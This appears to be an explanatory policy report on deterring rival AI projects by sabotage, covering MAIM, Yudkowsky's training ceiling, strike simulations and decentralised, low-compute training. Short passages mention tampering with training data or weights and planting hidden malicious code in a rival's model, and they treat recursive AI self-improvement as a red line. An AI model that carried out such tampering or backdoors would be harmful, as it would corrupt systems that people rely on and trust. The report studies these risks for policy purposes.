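# Deterring dangerous AI by sabotage when training needs little computing power

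## What do proposals to deter AI development by sabotage say?

Under proposals for deterrence by sabotage, a state that fears a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project would threaten to wreck it before completion, by hacking, tampering or bombing, in the hope that the threat alone keeps the rival from trying to build dangerous AI. Two versions dominate the discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in TIME in March 2023 for a worldwide limit on AI training, enforced by airstrikes if necessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a standoff between great powers that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

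Both versions assume that a dangerous system needs a large data center, which an intelligence agency can find and a missile can hit. But researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less hardware, and someone might eventually find a way to train a dangerous system on machines that would fit in an ordinary office building (a "low-compute system" from here on). If governments knew or strongly suspected that such a breakthrough existed, much of the case for deterrence by sabotage would need rethinking.

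### Compute and coercion

"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a training run's size in total FLOP. Chips are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second, so an "H100-equivalent" is any hardware that matches that speed. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds). That is slightly more than the research group Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Yudkowsky wrote.

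Training builds an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model. Before training ends, a saboteur has one unfinished project to disrupt. Afterwards, the weights are a file that the owner can copy to other machines. Once the owner has done so, a strike on the original data center destroys some hardware but leaves the AI intact.

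The theory of threats comes from the Cold War. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, distinguished two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, as when a country builds air defenses that can stop enemy bombers from reaching their targets. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation without making the attack harder to carry out, as when a country with no air defenses promises to destroy the attacker's cities. The economist Thomas Schelling added compellence, the use of threats to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. The standard example is the American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962, which was meant to get Soviet missiles off the island.

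Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence. A state that wants to deter can announce its red line (the act that will trigger its response) and then wait, possibly forever, but a state that wants to compel has to set a deadline and usually has to start hurting its target, which then has to back down in public. In both cases the target must also believe that giving way will end the pressure, because a government that expects to be bombed whatever it does has no reason to stop.

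### Yudkowsky's ceiling on training

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought this was far too little. He believed that building an AI much smarter than humans, under anything like current conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and that there would be no second attempt after a failure.

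He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs that would bind governments and militaries as well as companies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train a system. They would move the ceiling "downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms." If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

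The falling limit on training compute tends to get less attention than the airstrikes, but it is the part of the proposal most relevant to low-compute systems. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. A limit that blocks that capability today must then fall to a third after one year, a ninth after two and less than a hundredth after five. At some point it would cover hardware that universities and mid-sized firms own, and the potential targets would no longer be a small number of unusual data centers. Yudkowsky saw that the limit would have to fall, but he didn't explain in the article how enforcement would work once it had fallen a long way.

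Two days after publication, Yudkowsky added a clarification because some readers had taken the article as a call for nuclear strikes. He wrote that he had meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He wanted allied governments to accept the risk of that retaliation, but he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

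In the same addendum, Yudkowsky considered a case in which the United States, Britain and China all believe that a large Russian cluster might kill their populations, and would therefore destroy it even if Russia had credibly promised to retaliate. He argued that they need to say so clearly and well in advance, because the worst case is one in which Russia expects them to back down and they do not. This argument holds even if they are wrong about the danger, because the war would result from Russia misjudging what they intend to do.

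He conceded that striking a country that never signed the agreement would be extraordinary, since treaties normally bind only their members. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum debated this precedent in the comments under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, the site's copy of extracts from the article. One commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria and observed that neither attack had led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had hit a country without nuclear weapons. That seems right, and it makes the two strikes limited evidence about a strike on Russia or China.

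*Correction: the last sentence above should read "The reply is sound, and it limits what the precedents can show about a strike on Russia or China."*

Another commenter attributed the disagreement to different estimates of the risk, saying the plan makes sense for someone who is 99% sure of extinction and is insane for someone who puts the risk below 20%. But a 20% chance of everyone dying is still enormous, and a government might accept some danger of war to remove it. The objection to the plan is stronger if destroying one data center removes only a small part of the total risk while adding a lot to the risk of nuclear war. This is more plausible when training needs little computing power, because destroying each site would then matter less.

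### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote their proposal. They doubted that a moratorium could hold, because militaries want many of the capabilities it would forbid and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also rejected a crash program to reach superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) first, because it assumes that rivals would do nothing to stop it.

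According to these proposals, states have reason to intervene when a rival races ahead in AI, because the rival could lose control of its AI and endanger every other state, or keep control and gain a lasting military advantage that threatens their survival. The pressure to intervene grows if AI systems take over AI research, since even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year and leave little time to respond.

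Hendrycks and colleagues set out the possible responses as a ladder:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies learn what the rival is building, where, and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with the training data, the weights or the training process, so that the finished model disappoints. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which helps to hide the interference.
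3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker disables cooling systems or power plants, and accepts that the victim will notice.
4. Kinetic attack, meaning physical strikes on data centers. The three think that this will probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or climbs an existing military ladder.

In Snyder's terms, the second, third and fourth rungs are denial because they make the project fail, and the fifth is punishment. If the rival has already begun its training run, demanding that it stop is compellence, which Schelling described as harder than deterrence. A single crisis could easily involve denial, punishment and compellence.

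Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on preemption, unlike the nuclear standoff its name recalls, mutual assured destruction (MAD), which relies on retaliation. Under MAD, each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, and this deters attack because the attacker cannot prevent the response. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes building a superintelligence, because a completed one might be able to protect itself or its owner, and its weights may by then exist in many copies. A state that detects an AI project late may therefore have no useful response left, whereas a nuclear power that detects an attack late can still retaliate from its submarines.

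The trigger is also less clear than a missile launch, because an AI project becomes threatening gradually and someone has to judge when it has gone too far. Strictly speaking, much of MAIM is prevention rather than preemption, since strategists usually reserve "preemption" for attacks on an imminent threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep the standoff stable. States should make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that a rival does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They should improve their cyber options, so that they can disable a project without missiles. They should build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They should also distinguish projects that bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. To do this, they could use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections, perhaps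 by AI systems that could protect commercial secrets.

The first measure is in some tension with the second rung, because deterrence requires the rival to expect sabotage, while covert sabotage succeeds by going unnoticed. A state whose training run keeps failing might conclude that its engineers made mistakes, and try again. States would probably publicize their general ability to sabotage and hide each operation, as they do with espionage, though this makes it harder to signal a precise red line.

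*Superintelligence Strategy* presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as both a description of the current situation and a policy. It argues that MAIM is already the default because data centers are vulnerable and AI companies are fairly easy to spy on, so any state that makes a bid for dominance must expect rivals to disable its project. On this view, states don't need a treaty first. They only have to recognize the situation and maintain it, much as the nuclear powers had to maintain mutual assured destruction.

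This claim conflates vulnerability with deterrence. Large data centers are clearly vulnerable to some attacks, but deterrence also requires that leaders expect an attack and change their plans because of it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue from incentives that leaders would do this, but they give no example of a government that held back an AI project for fear of sabotage. The descriptive claim also depends on how much hardware training needs. If MAIM is the default because data centers are vulnerable, a change in that amount could end it without any government decision.

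### The debate in late 2026

Talk of striking data centers has since moved into mainstream American security policy. On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific program, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes for the sake of analysis that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists, and asks what the United States and China would then do. He uses AGI to mean AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence.

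Press coverage in early September focused on bombing. In passages quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes says that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and judges that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." He notes that conventional munitions can destroy data centers, but calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. The French site Developpez.com put that warning near the top of *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

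CNAS formally recommends something milder than the headlines, which is that the US government "conduct a scenario exercise" on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event on September 3, Stokes added that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence would justify intervening. Both proposals are to study the option, which suggests that Stokes does not think Washington has a settled plan.

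Stokes also disputes a premise of MAIM, arguing that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. If so, a rival has less reason to risk war at the first sign of success. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are talking about superintelligence, which a state might turn into power much faster. That reply has some force, but it requires the saboteur to know whether a rival is about to build AGI or superintelligence.

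The reaction in China was hostile. In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose title begins "Reckless in the extreme", the news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported the charge that Stokes had turned a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. Some Americans who take AGI seriously also object. In his speech *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, called talk of bombing data centers irresponsible and warned that the idea was spreading in capitals around the world.

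Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* recounts that Iranian missiles and drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Iran was retaliating in a regional war, not trying to halt AI training, so the strikes are evidence that states will target data centers but little evidence about deterrence.

Meanwhile, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have developed the treaty half of Yudkowsky's proposal into a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would halt dangerous advances while leaving current, safe applications available.

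The most direct criticism of MAIM is that a state may not know when to strike, and that a failed strike could leave it facing a more dangerous rival. Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* argues that a rival's progress toward superintelligence gives off no signal as clear as an incoming missile. Sabotage may also fail, particularly if developers spread training over many places, and the attacker then faces an opponent that has superintelligence and knows who attacked it. A state that cannot tell whether its rival has crossed the line has an incentive to keep up low-level sabotage all the time. Stokes similarly worries that AGI may arrive without any distinct or observable moment. Both problems arise even when the training site is enormous and everyone knows where it is.

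## What does sabotage depend on, and how well would it work against large data centers?

To stop an AI project by sabotage, a government has to find the hardware, reach it, and keep the owner from replacing it. Large data centers are fairly easy to find, and a state with long-range weapons can reach many of them. Replacement is the bigger problem, because the countries a saboteur would most want to stop are adding new chips very quickly.

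### The large-site assumption

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to MAIM's critics by Hendrycks and his Center for AI Safety colleague Khoja, states the physical facts on which the proposal relies. They write that frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They add that most AI companies have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

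Large data centers are hard to bury because nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, which has to be removed. Modern War Institute describes training clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs and expects that a single training run could soon draw up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. A developer who buried such a site would still need power lines and cooling equipment on the surface, where satellites can photograph them and missiles can hit them.

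Developers also have reasons to build a few huge sites instead of many small ones. The chips that train a model have to exchange data constantly, which is easiest when they are close together. Only some places offer enough power and a quick permit. So a large share of each country's AI compute is in a few dozen places.

Recent drone strikes support the claim that data centers are fragile. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, the Iranian drones that struck three Amazon facilities on March 1, 2026 damaged the structures, interrupted the power, and set off fire suppression systems that caused water damage. But those facilities were within easy reach of Iran. A training site in the American Midwest or inland China would be much harder to hit, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

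Hendrycks and Khoja say only that AI development is *currently* vulnerable. They expect that a developer could fix many of the weaknesses, but that doing so would take time and money and set it back relative to its competitors. This seems right for a developer in a close race, though a government with a comfortable lead might accept the delay and expense.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

Deterrence takes more than vulnerable buildings. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis drew on the work of the political scientist Michael Mazarr to set out what a deterrent threat needs:

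1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target stands to gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

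Abecassis concluded that MAIM does badly on most of these even though training needs large data centers. He thought the main failure was the lack of a clear red line that a rival can monitor. He also doubted that sabotage could guarantee that a project fails, so he doubted that the threat would outweigh the attraction of superintelligence. His verdict on will and responsiveness was more mixed. A state can demonstrate its resolve by escalating step by step, and cautious leaders might well avoid a huge investment that a rival is likely to wreck. But fear of losing the race could also push them into risks they would normally refuse.

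### The dispute over red lines

Hendrycks's preferred red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next. This red line has the advantage of targeting the activity that seems most likely to lead to superintelligence quickly, and it would leave most commercial AI alone.

MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Permitted work, such as AI systems that write software, might be very close to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. A rival could also approach the line in small steps. AI already speeds up researchers somewhat, and if that help grows a little with each model, a foreign government would have no clear reason to attack in any particular month.

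If the line were moved earlier, a ban on the dangerous capability would cover much ordinary commercial development, because a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will do, and a finished model can gain abilities when someone gives it better tools or further training. A foreign intelligence service has to judge a model's abilities from outside. CNAS recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, which suggests that the country does not yet have an adequate one.

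Inspections would help, but MIRI considers it circular to plan on obtaining them by threatening sabotage, because the threat needs a line that the deterring state can monitor, and it can't do that without inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja have three answers:

- **There is enough time to react.** Most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, rather than days or weeks.
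- **Deterrence can work without a precise line.** American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid to find out.
- **States can clarify the line as they go.** They can talk to each other, and if talking fails, early and limited sabotage tells the rival that it has gone too far. Any inspections that follow would then make earlier and finer lines enforceable.

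Imprecise lines can deter, but the power grid example involves uncertainty about the response to an event that everyone would notice. With AI, the deterring state may not know whether the event is happening at all. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* offers a similar comparison. NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before it is shot down, and Russia is still more careful than it would otherwise be. This example also involves an event that is easy to detect, since the aircraft shows up on radar.

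Espionage offers a partial way out of the circle. If AI companies are as easy to spy on as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, a rival could learn a lot about a recursion before any inspector arrives. But this works only if the companies stay easy to spy on. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists policies that someone who favors MAIM might want, including not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would presumably also make it easier for criminals and hostile states to steal the finished models.

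MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Governments can count chip factories and data centers far more easily than they can measure how much of a company's research is done by AI, but they would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. This is probably the best available answer to the red-line problem, though it depends even more on the assumption that dangerous training needs a lot of hardware.

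### Sabotage short of bombing

Covert tampering is the cheapest option, but it probably achieves the least against a careful developer. Engineers closely monitor a model's performance and save copies of it during training. If they notice a problem, they can restore the last good copy and lose only the work done since then.

An attacker could instead write malicious software that physically destroys equipment. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program this way. MIRI notes that even this successful attack probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips from several manufacturers, run by several organizations, would be harder to destroy all at once, and operators who saw the attack spreading could turn off the power.

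Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players take the roles of governments and companies. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. Progress slowed on both sides, but he had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted it. He acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because he had seen only a limited number of games and their outcomes depend on what the organizers and players believe about sabotage.

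Tampering might do more if it made the United States distrust its own model. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model in weapons or military planning, the uses that would have to provide any decisive advantage. A saboteur who can't stop the training could therefore still make the model less useful, at least until the developer checked or retrained it.

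*Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other quiet sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Cyberattacks encourage developers to harden their projects, because each attack reveals a weakness that they can then repair.

### A simulation of strikes on compute

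A 2026 simulation models the most violent form of sabotage, conventional strikes on the United States' or China's AI hardware. It estimates how long a strike would delay a chosen capability, such as an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers.

The target is an amount of "effective compute", which combines the hardware a developer has with the quality of its methods. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for a given result, every chip counts double. The simulation takes future chip supply from an existing forecast and uses Epoch AI's data on clusters to estimate how each country's chips are distributed. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute, and its share falls to 9% by the time of the strike as the United States closes off smuggling and remote access. The simulation uses a separate model of software progress, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project,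 to calculate how quickly methods improve given the compute available for research.

A strike removes some of the hardware, and the simulation compares the new path with the old one. There are three levels of attack.

**Minimal strikes** hit either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain. Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute has little effect on the timeline. The maximum delay from attacking the supply chain is almost ten times as long. Fewer than about ten plants make and package the most advanced chips, and destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of new supply for years. But attacking the supply chain works best early, because by the time there is clear evidence of dangerous AI, the targeted country has already installed most of the chips it needs.

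**Medium strikes** hit both the data centers and the supply chain. The maximum delay is not much longer than from strikes on the supply chain alone, but the attack stays effective until later in AI development. A defender that has lost its existing chips depends on new ones, so losing the factories delays it more.

In **maximal strikes**, the attacker destroys 90% of the defender's compute, then 90% of whatever comes online each month, indefinitely. This amounts to a permanent air war against a nuclear power, but it delays AI far more than a single round of strikes because few new chips leave the factories and most of those are destroyed after installation.

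The overall estimate is that sabotage would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario.

#### Why the damage washes out

Some simplified arithmetic helps explain why destroying 90% of a country's compute would have a small effect. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and a strike destroys 90% of it but leaves chip production alone. New chips restore the original stock in about 11 months. Two years after the strike, the country has 3.1 times its original stock, compared with 4 times without the strike, which puts it less than five months behind schedule. The true delay would be somewhat longer, because researchers also lose the experiments they would have run in the meantime.

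The time a country needs to recover from a strike depends heavily on how fast its stock of computing power is growing. If the stock grew by only 25% a year, recovery would take almost three years. Strikes are therefore least effective during a building boom, which is also when a rival is most likely to be alarmed.

More efficient algorithms also offset the damage, because they let a developer do more with the chips that survive. Missiles can't destroy ideas that researchers have already published or written down, and researchers continue to develop new ones on the surviving hardware.

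#### Pooling the surviving chips

The defender can also take chips from less important uses. In the simulation, a government responds to an attack by giving 90% of the country's surviving and future compute to its leading AI company, which devotes all of it to research and training.

Suppose that this company originally had a quarter of the country's compute and used 60% of its share for research, or 15% of the national total, with the rest serving customers. After a strike that destroys 90% of the country's chips, the company receives nine-tenths of what remains, or 9% of the original total. If it uses all of this for research, the country's most important project has lost only 40% of its research compute. If the strike had destroyed half the chips instead, the company would have ended up with 45% of the original total, three times what it had previously used for research.

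In the simulation, pooling compute almost offsets the effect of a medium strike. After a minimal attack on the supply chain, pooling can leave the leading company with more compute than it would have had without the attack. If a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, frightened the US government into nationalizing AI, it could therefore speed up the American project it was meant to slow down.

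A sufficiently worried government might pool its chips even without an attack. The strike would then not be the cause of the extra compute, and the defender would have less left to pool afterwards. So pooling would probably offset less of the strike's effect if both governments already take superintelligence seriously.

#### How far to trust the estimate

Some of the simulation's assumptions make strikes look weaker than they might be. The most important is that the defender keeps racing regardless of cost. Private investors and insurers would probably not want to pay for new data centers that a foreign air force intends to bomb, and a government would have to replace their money. The simulation also counts only damage to compute, not attacks on power grids or researchers. Finally, it assumes that AI systems increasingly automate AI research, so methods improve very fast near the end. If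 methods improve more slowly than that, a late strike would cause a longer delay.

Other assumptions favor the attacker. One is that every strike succeeds, although the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites in a well-defended country, and one site might contain several data halls and grid connections that each need their own missile. The assumptions also leave out what happens after the country retaliates.

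China would find all of this much harder than the United States would. It would have more American sites to destroy and less ability to strike far from home, and it relies on Nvidia chips from the same supply chain. Delaney adds that China seemingly cannot launch its long-range missiles in a way that shows Washington they carry conventional warheads. China is therefore less able to carry out strikes, even though it has more reason to use them because it is behind in compute.

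The exact figures are unreliable because they combine several uncertain forecasts. It seems more certain that, to stop a project, strikes must keep the developer from replacing what they destroy, and that only a continuing campaign comes close to doing that.

### Is a delay enough?

A threat of delay may not deter a state that thinks superintelligence would bring it global dominance. If its leaders value success at 100 times the cost of the project and simply compare expected gains and losses, they will go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 99% chance of defeating the project. Real leaders are more cautious than this, but sabotage that only delays success is far from 99% likely to prevent it.

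Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to abandon its AI program. The state loses the program whether it gives it up or rivals wreck it, so the threat adds little beyond the wasted money, unless the attacker also threatens something unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A developer that fears sabotage has to divert money from research to protection. If rivals reserve their most severe threats for the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the developer also has a reason to choose safer ones. If it still fortifies its data centers and refuses all inspections, other states learn that its intentions are hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to delay destabilizing projects for some years, until states can set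 up a verification system.

A delay can also matter more in a race. If the leading state is six months ahead and expects an attack to set it back two years, continuing may put its rival ahead. This gives it a reason to hold back, provided that the rival's project would survive the retaliation. If both sides can sabotage each other, they both slow down, which is roughly what happened in the tabletop exercises.

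Delaney has tried to estimate how likely the whole process is, using the case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives three probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

- **70%** that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. China watches American AI closely, but its leaders may find the idea too speculative, and even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralize every nuclear weapon.
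- **60%** that China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. It would have little reason to trust American promises of restraint, but it would fear escalation and might prefer to copy American advances.
- **60%** that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, though hawks could still win the argument.

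Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that such dynamics slow AI by six months or more. That seems too low by his own definitions, because the second step already includes the six-month delay. The chance of the delay is therefore at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, while 25% is the chance that China causes the delay *and* the United States then backs down. A commenter on the review was more optimistic about cyberattacks and other low-level sabotage, with figures that multiply to about 60%, but put the chance that China would strike directly at only around 20%. These are personal judgments about a situation with no precedent, and the gap between them gives some idea of how uncertain they are.

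The value of a delay depends on what each side does with it, as well as on its length. Governments would want to use the extra years to work on AI safety or to negotiate, but after a physical attack the defender would probably move its research into hardened military facilities and look for AI capabilities that could prevent another one. Its leaders would also have less reason to trust an inspection agreement offered by the country that had just bombed them. Quiet sabotage might avoid some of these problems, though with a shorter delay.

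*Against racing to AGI* considers it implausible that deterrence would permanently halt AI progress, though it might hold back the most advanced systems for a while. The tabletop exercises and the strike simulation also suggest that sabotage would only delay progress, even when the targets are large data centers. A government that relies on sabotage therefore needs a plan for what to do during the delay.

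## How little computing power could a dangerous AI system need?

Strikes on data centers only make sense if the dangerous training happens in a data center. That could stop being true in three ways. A developer could spread one large run over many sites. Better methods could gradually shrink the run until it fits on modest hardware. Or someone could discover a new kind of AI that needs little compute from the start. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) judged that advances in distributed training would be difficult to reverse, and that more efficient algorithms or a new paradigm would be almost impossible to reverse.

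### Spreading one large run over many sites

When a model trains in a single data center, each chip processes some data, calculates a small correction to the weights, and shares it with the other chips before moving on. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, this happens several times a second. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years to train if home connections had to carry every correction in full.

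Low-communication training solves most of this problem by letting each site work alone for longer. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. All the sites then continue from the average. In the experiments that introduced DiLoCo, the best-known such method, sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the performance loss grows with the number of sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that scattered training is feasible but costs more than training in one place.

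*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Kryś, Sharma and Egan, identifies large companies as one of two groups that might want to split training among several sites. They might link their own data centers because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run split among a dozen sites across thousands of kilometers. A saboteur would then have a dozen targets instead of one, but each would still be among the largest industrial facilities in its country.

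Volunteers and small companies might instead pool chips scattered across the internet, which would be much harder to find and attack. At the end of 2025, the largest public training runs of this kind had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network, run by Covenant AI, achieved about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly what 2,200 H100s deliver at 40% of their top speed. Covenant AI published the results of its 72-billion-parameter training run in 2026.

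These projects are growing by a factor of about 20 a year, compared with 5 for the largest training runs. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organizers have to persuade a lot of people to lend them chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. That would have been enough to train GPT-4 but is far less than today's largest training runs use.

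This limit matters less for governments, which wouldn't have to recruit volunteers. But spreading a run across many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy almost 80,000 H100s for a year at 40% of top speed, and somebody would have to make, sell and power them. Distributed training therefore reduces the effectiveness of bombing more than that of controlling the chip supply.

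### Shrinking the run

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability each year, but the rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range, with the compute needed falling by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the existing estimates in February 2026 and settled on a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

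MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computing power needed to match an already demonstrated capability falls. Its data suggest a 16- to 60-fold reduction each year, and it forecasts a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. This is the more relevant measure if a dangerous system first appears in a huge data center and the worry is who can copy it. Followers usually improve faster than leaders because they know the goal is reachable and can often train on the leader's outputs.

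All these figures come from sparse data. Researchers typically find a few models of similar ability, plot how much compute each one used, and draw a line through the points. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million, in a year.

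The differences between more sensible estimates still matter a great deal. If the first dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP to train, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, someone could train an equally dangerous system with 10^24 FLOP after log(1,000) / log(*r*) years.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Where the figure comes from | Years from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
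| 2× | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 10 |
| 6× | High end of the same range | 3.9 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 3 |
| 20× | MIRI's forecast for catching up | 2.3 |

#### Do small runs benefit as much as large ones?

The table assumes that a better method helps small runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this has mostly been false. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small language models, removed the main innovations of that period one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. With published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, the total was still less than 100-fold.

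They propose that a few innovations become more valuable as training runs get larger. The most important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. In their experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolate that this advantage had grown to about 350 times by 2023. The other innovation was a correction to how developers balance the size of a model against the amount of data. Together, these two changes explain 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale). Much of the progress therefore came from companies using the same few ideas at a larger scale.

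Later work supports part of this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year. At that rate, cutting the computing power needed for training from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP would take 15 years. Over the whole period, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7.

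There is now decent evidence that progress has been slow in small runs. The evidence that the same innovations give enormous gains in large runs is weaker. The largest models in the Gundlach experiments had only about 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusion extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats it as established that the innovations help large runs more.

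This is less reassuring than it sounds, because "small" in these experiments means far less than 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size is about 75 times bigger than the 2023 training budget at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate very large gains (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP), and 100,000 times bigger than anything Patel and Han trained. If the extrapolation is right, a group with 10^24 FLOP would already get most of the benefits of scale. The finding is mainly evidence against dangerous training on a laptop, and is much weaker evidence against dangerous training by a government with a roomful of chips.

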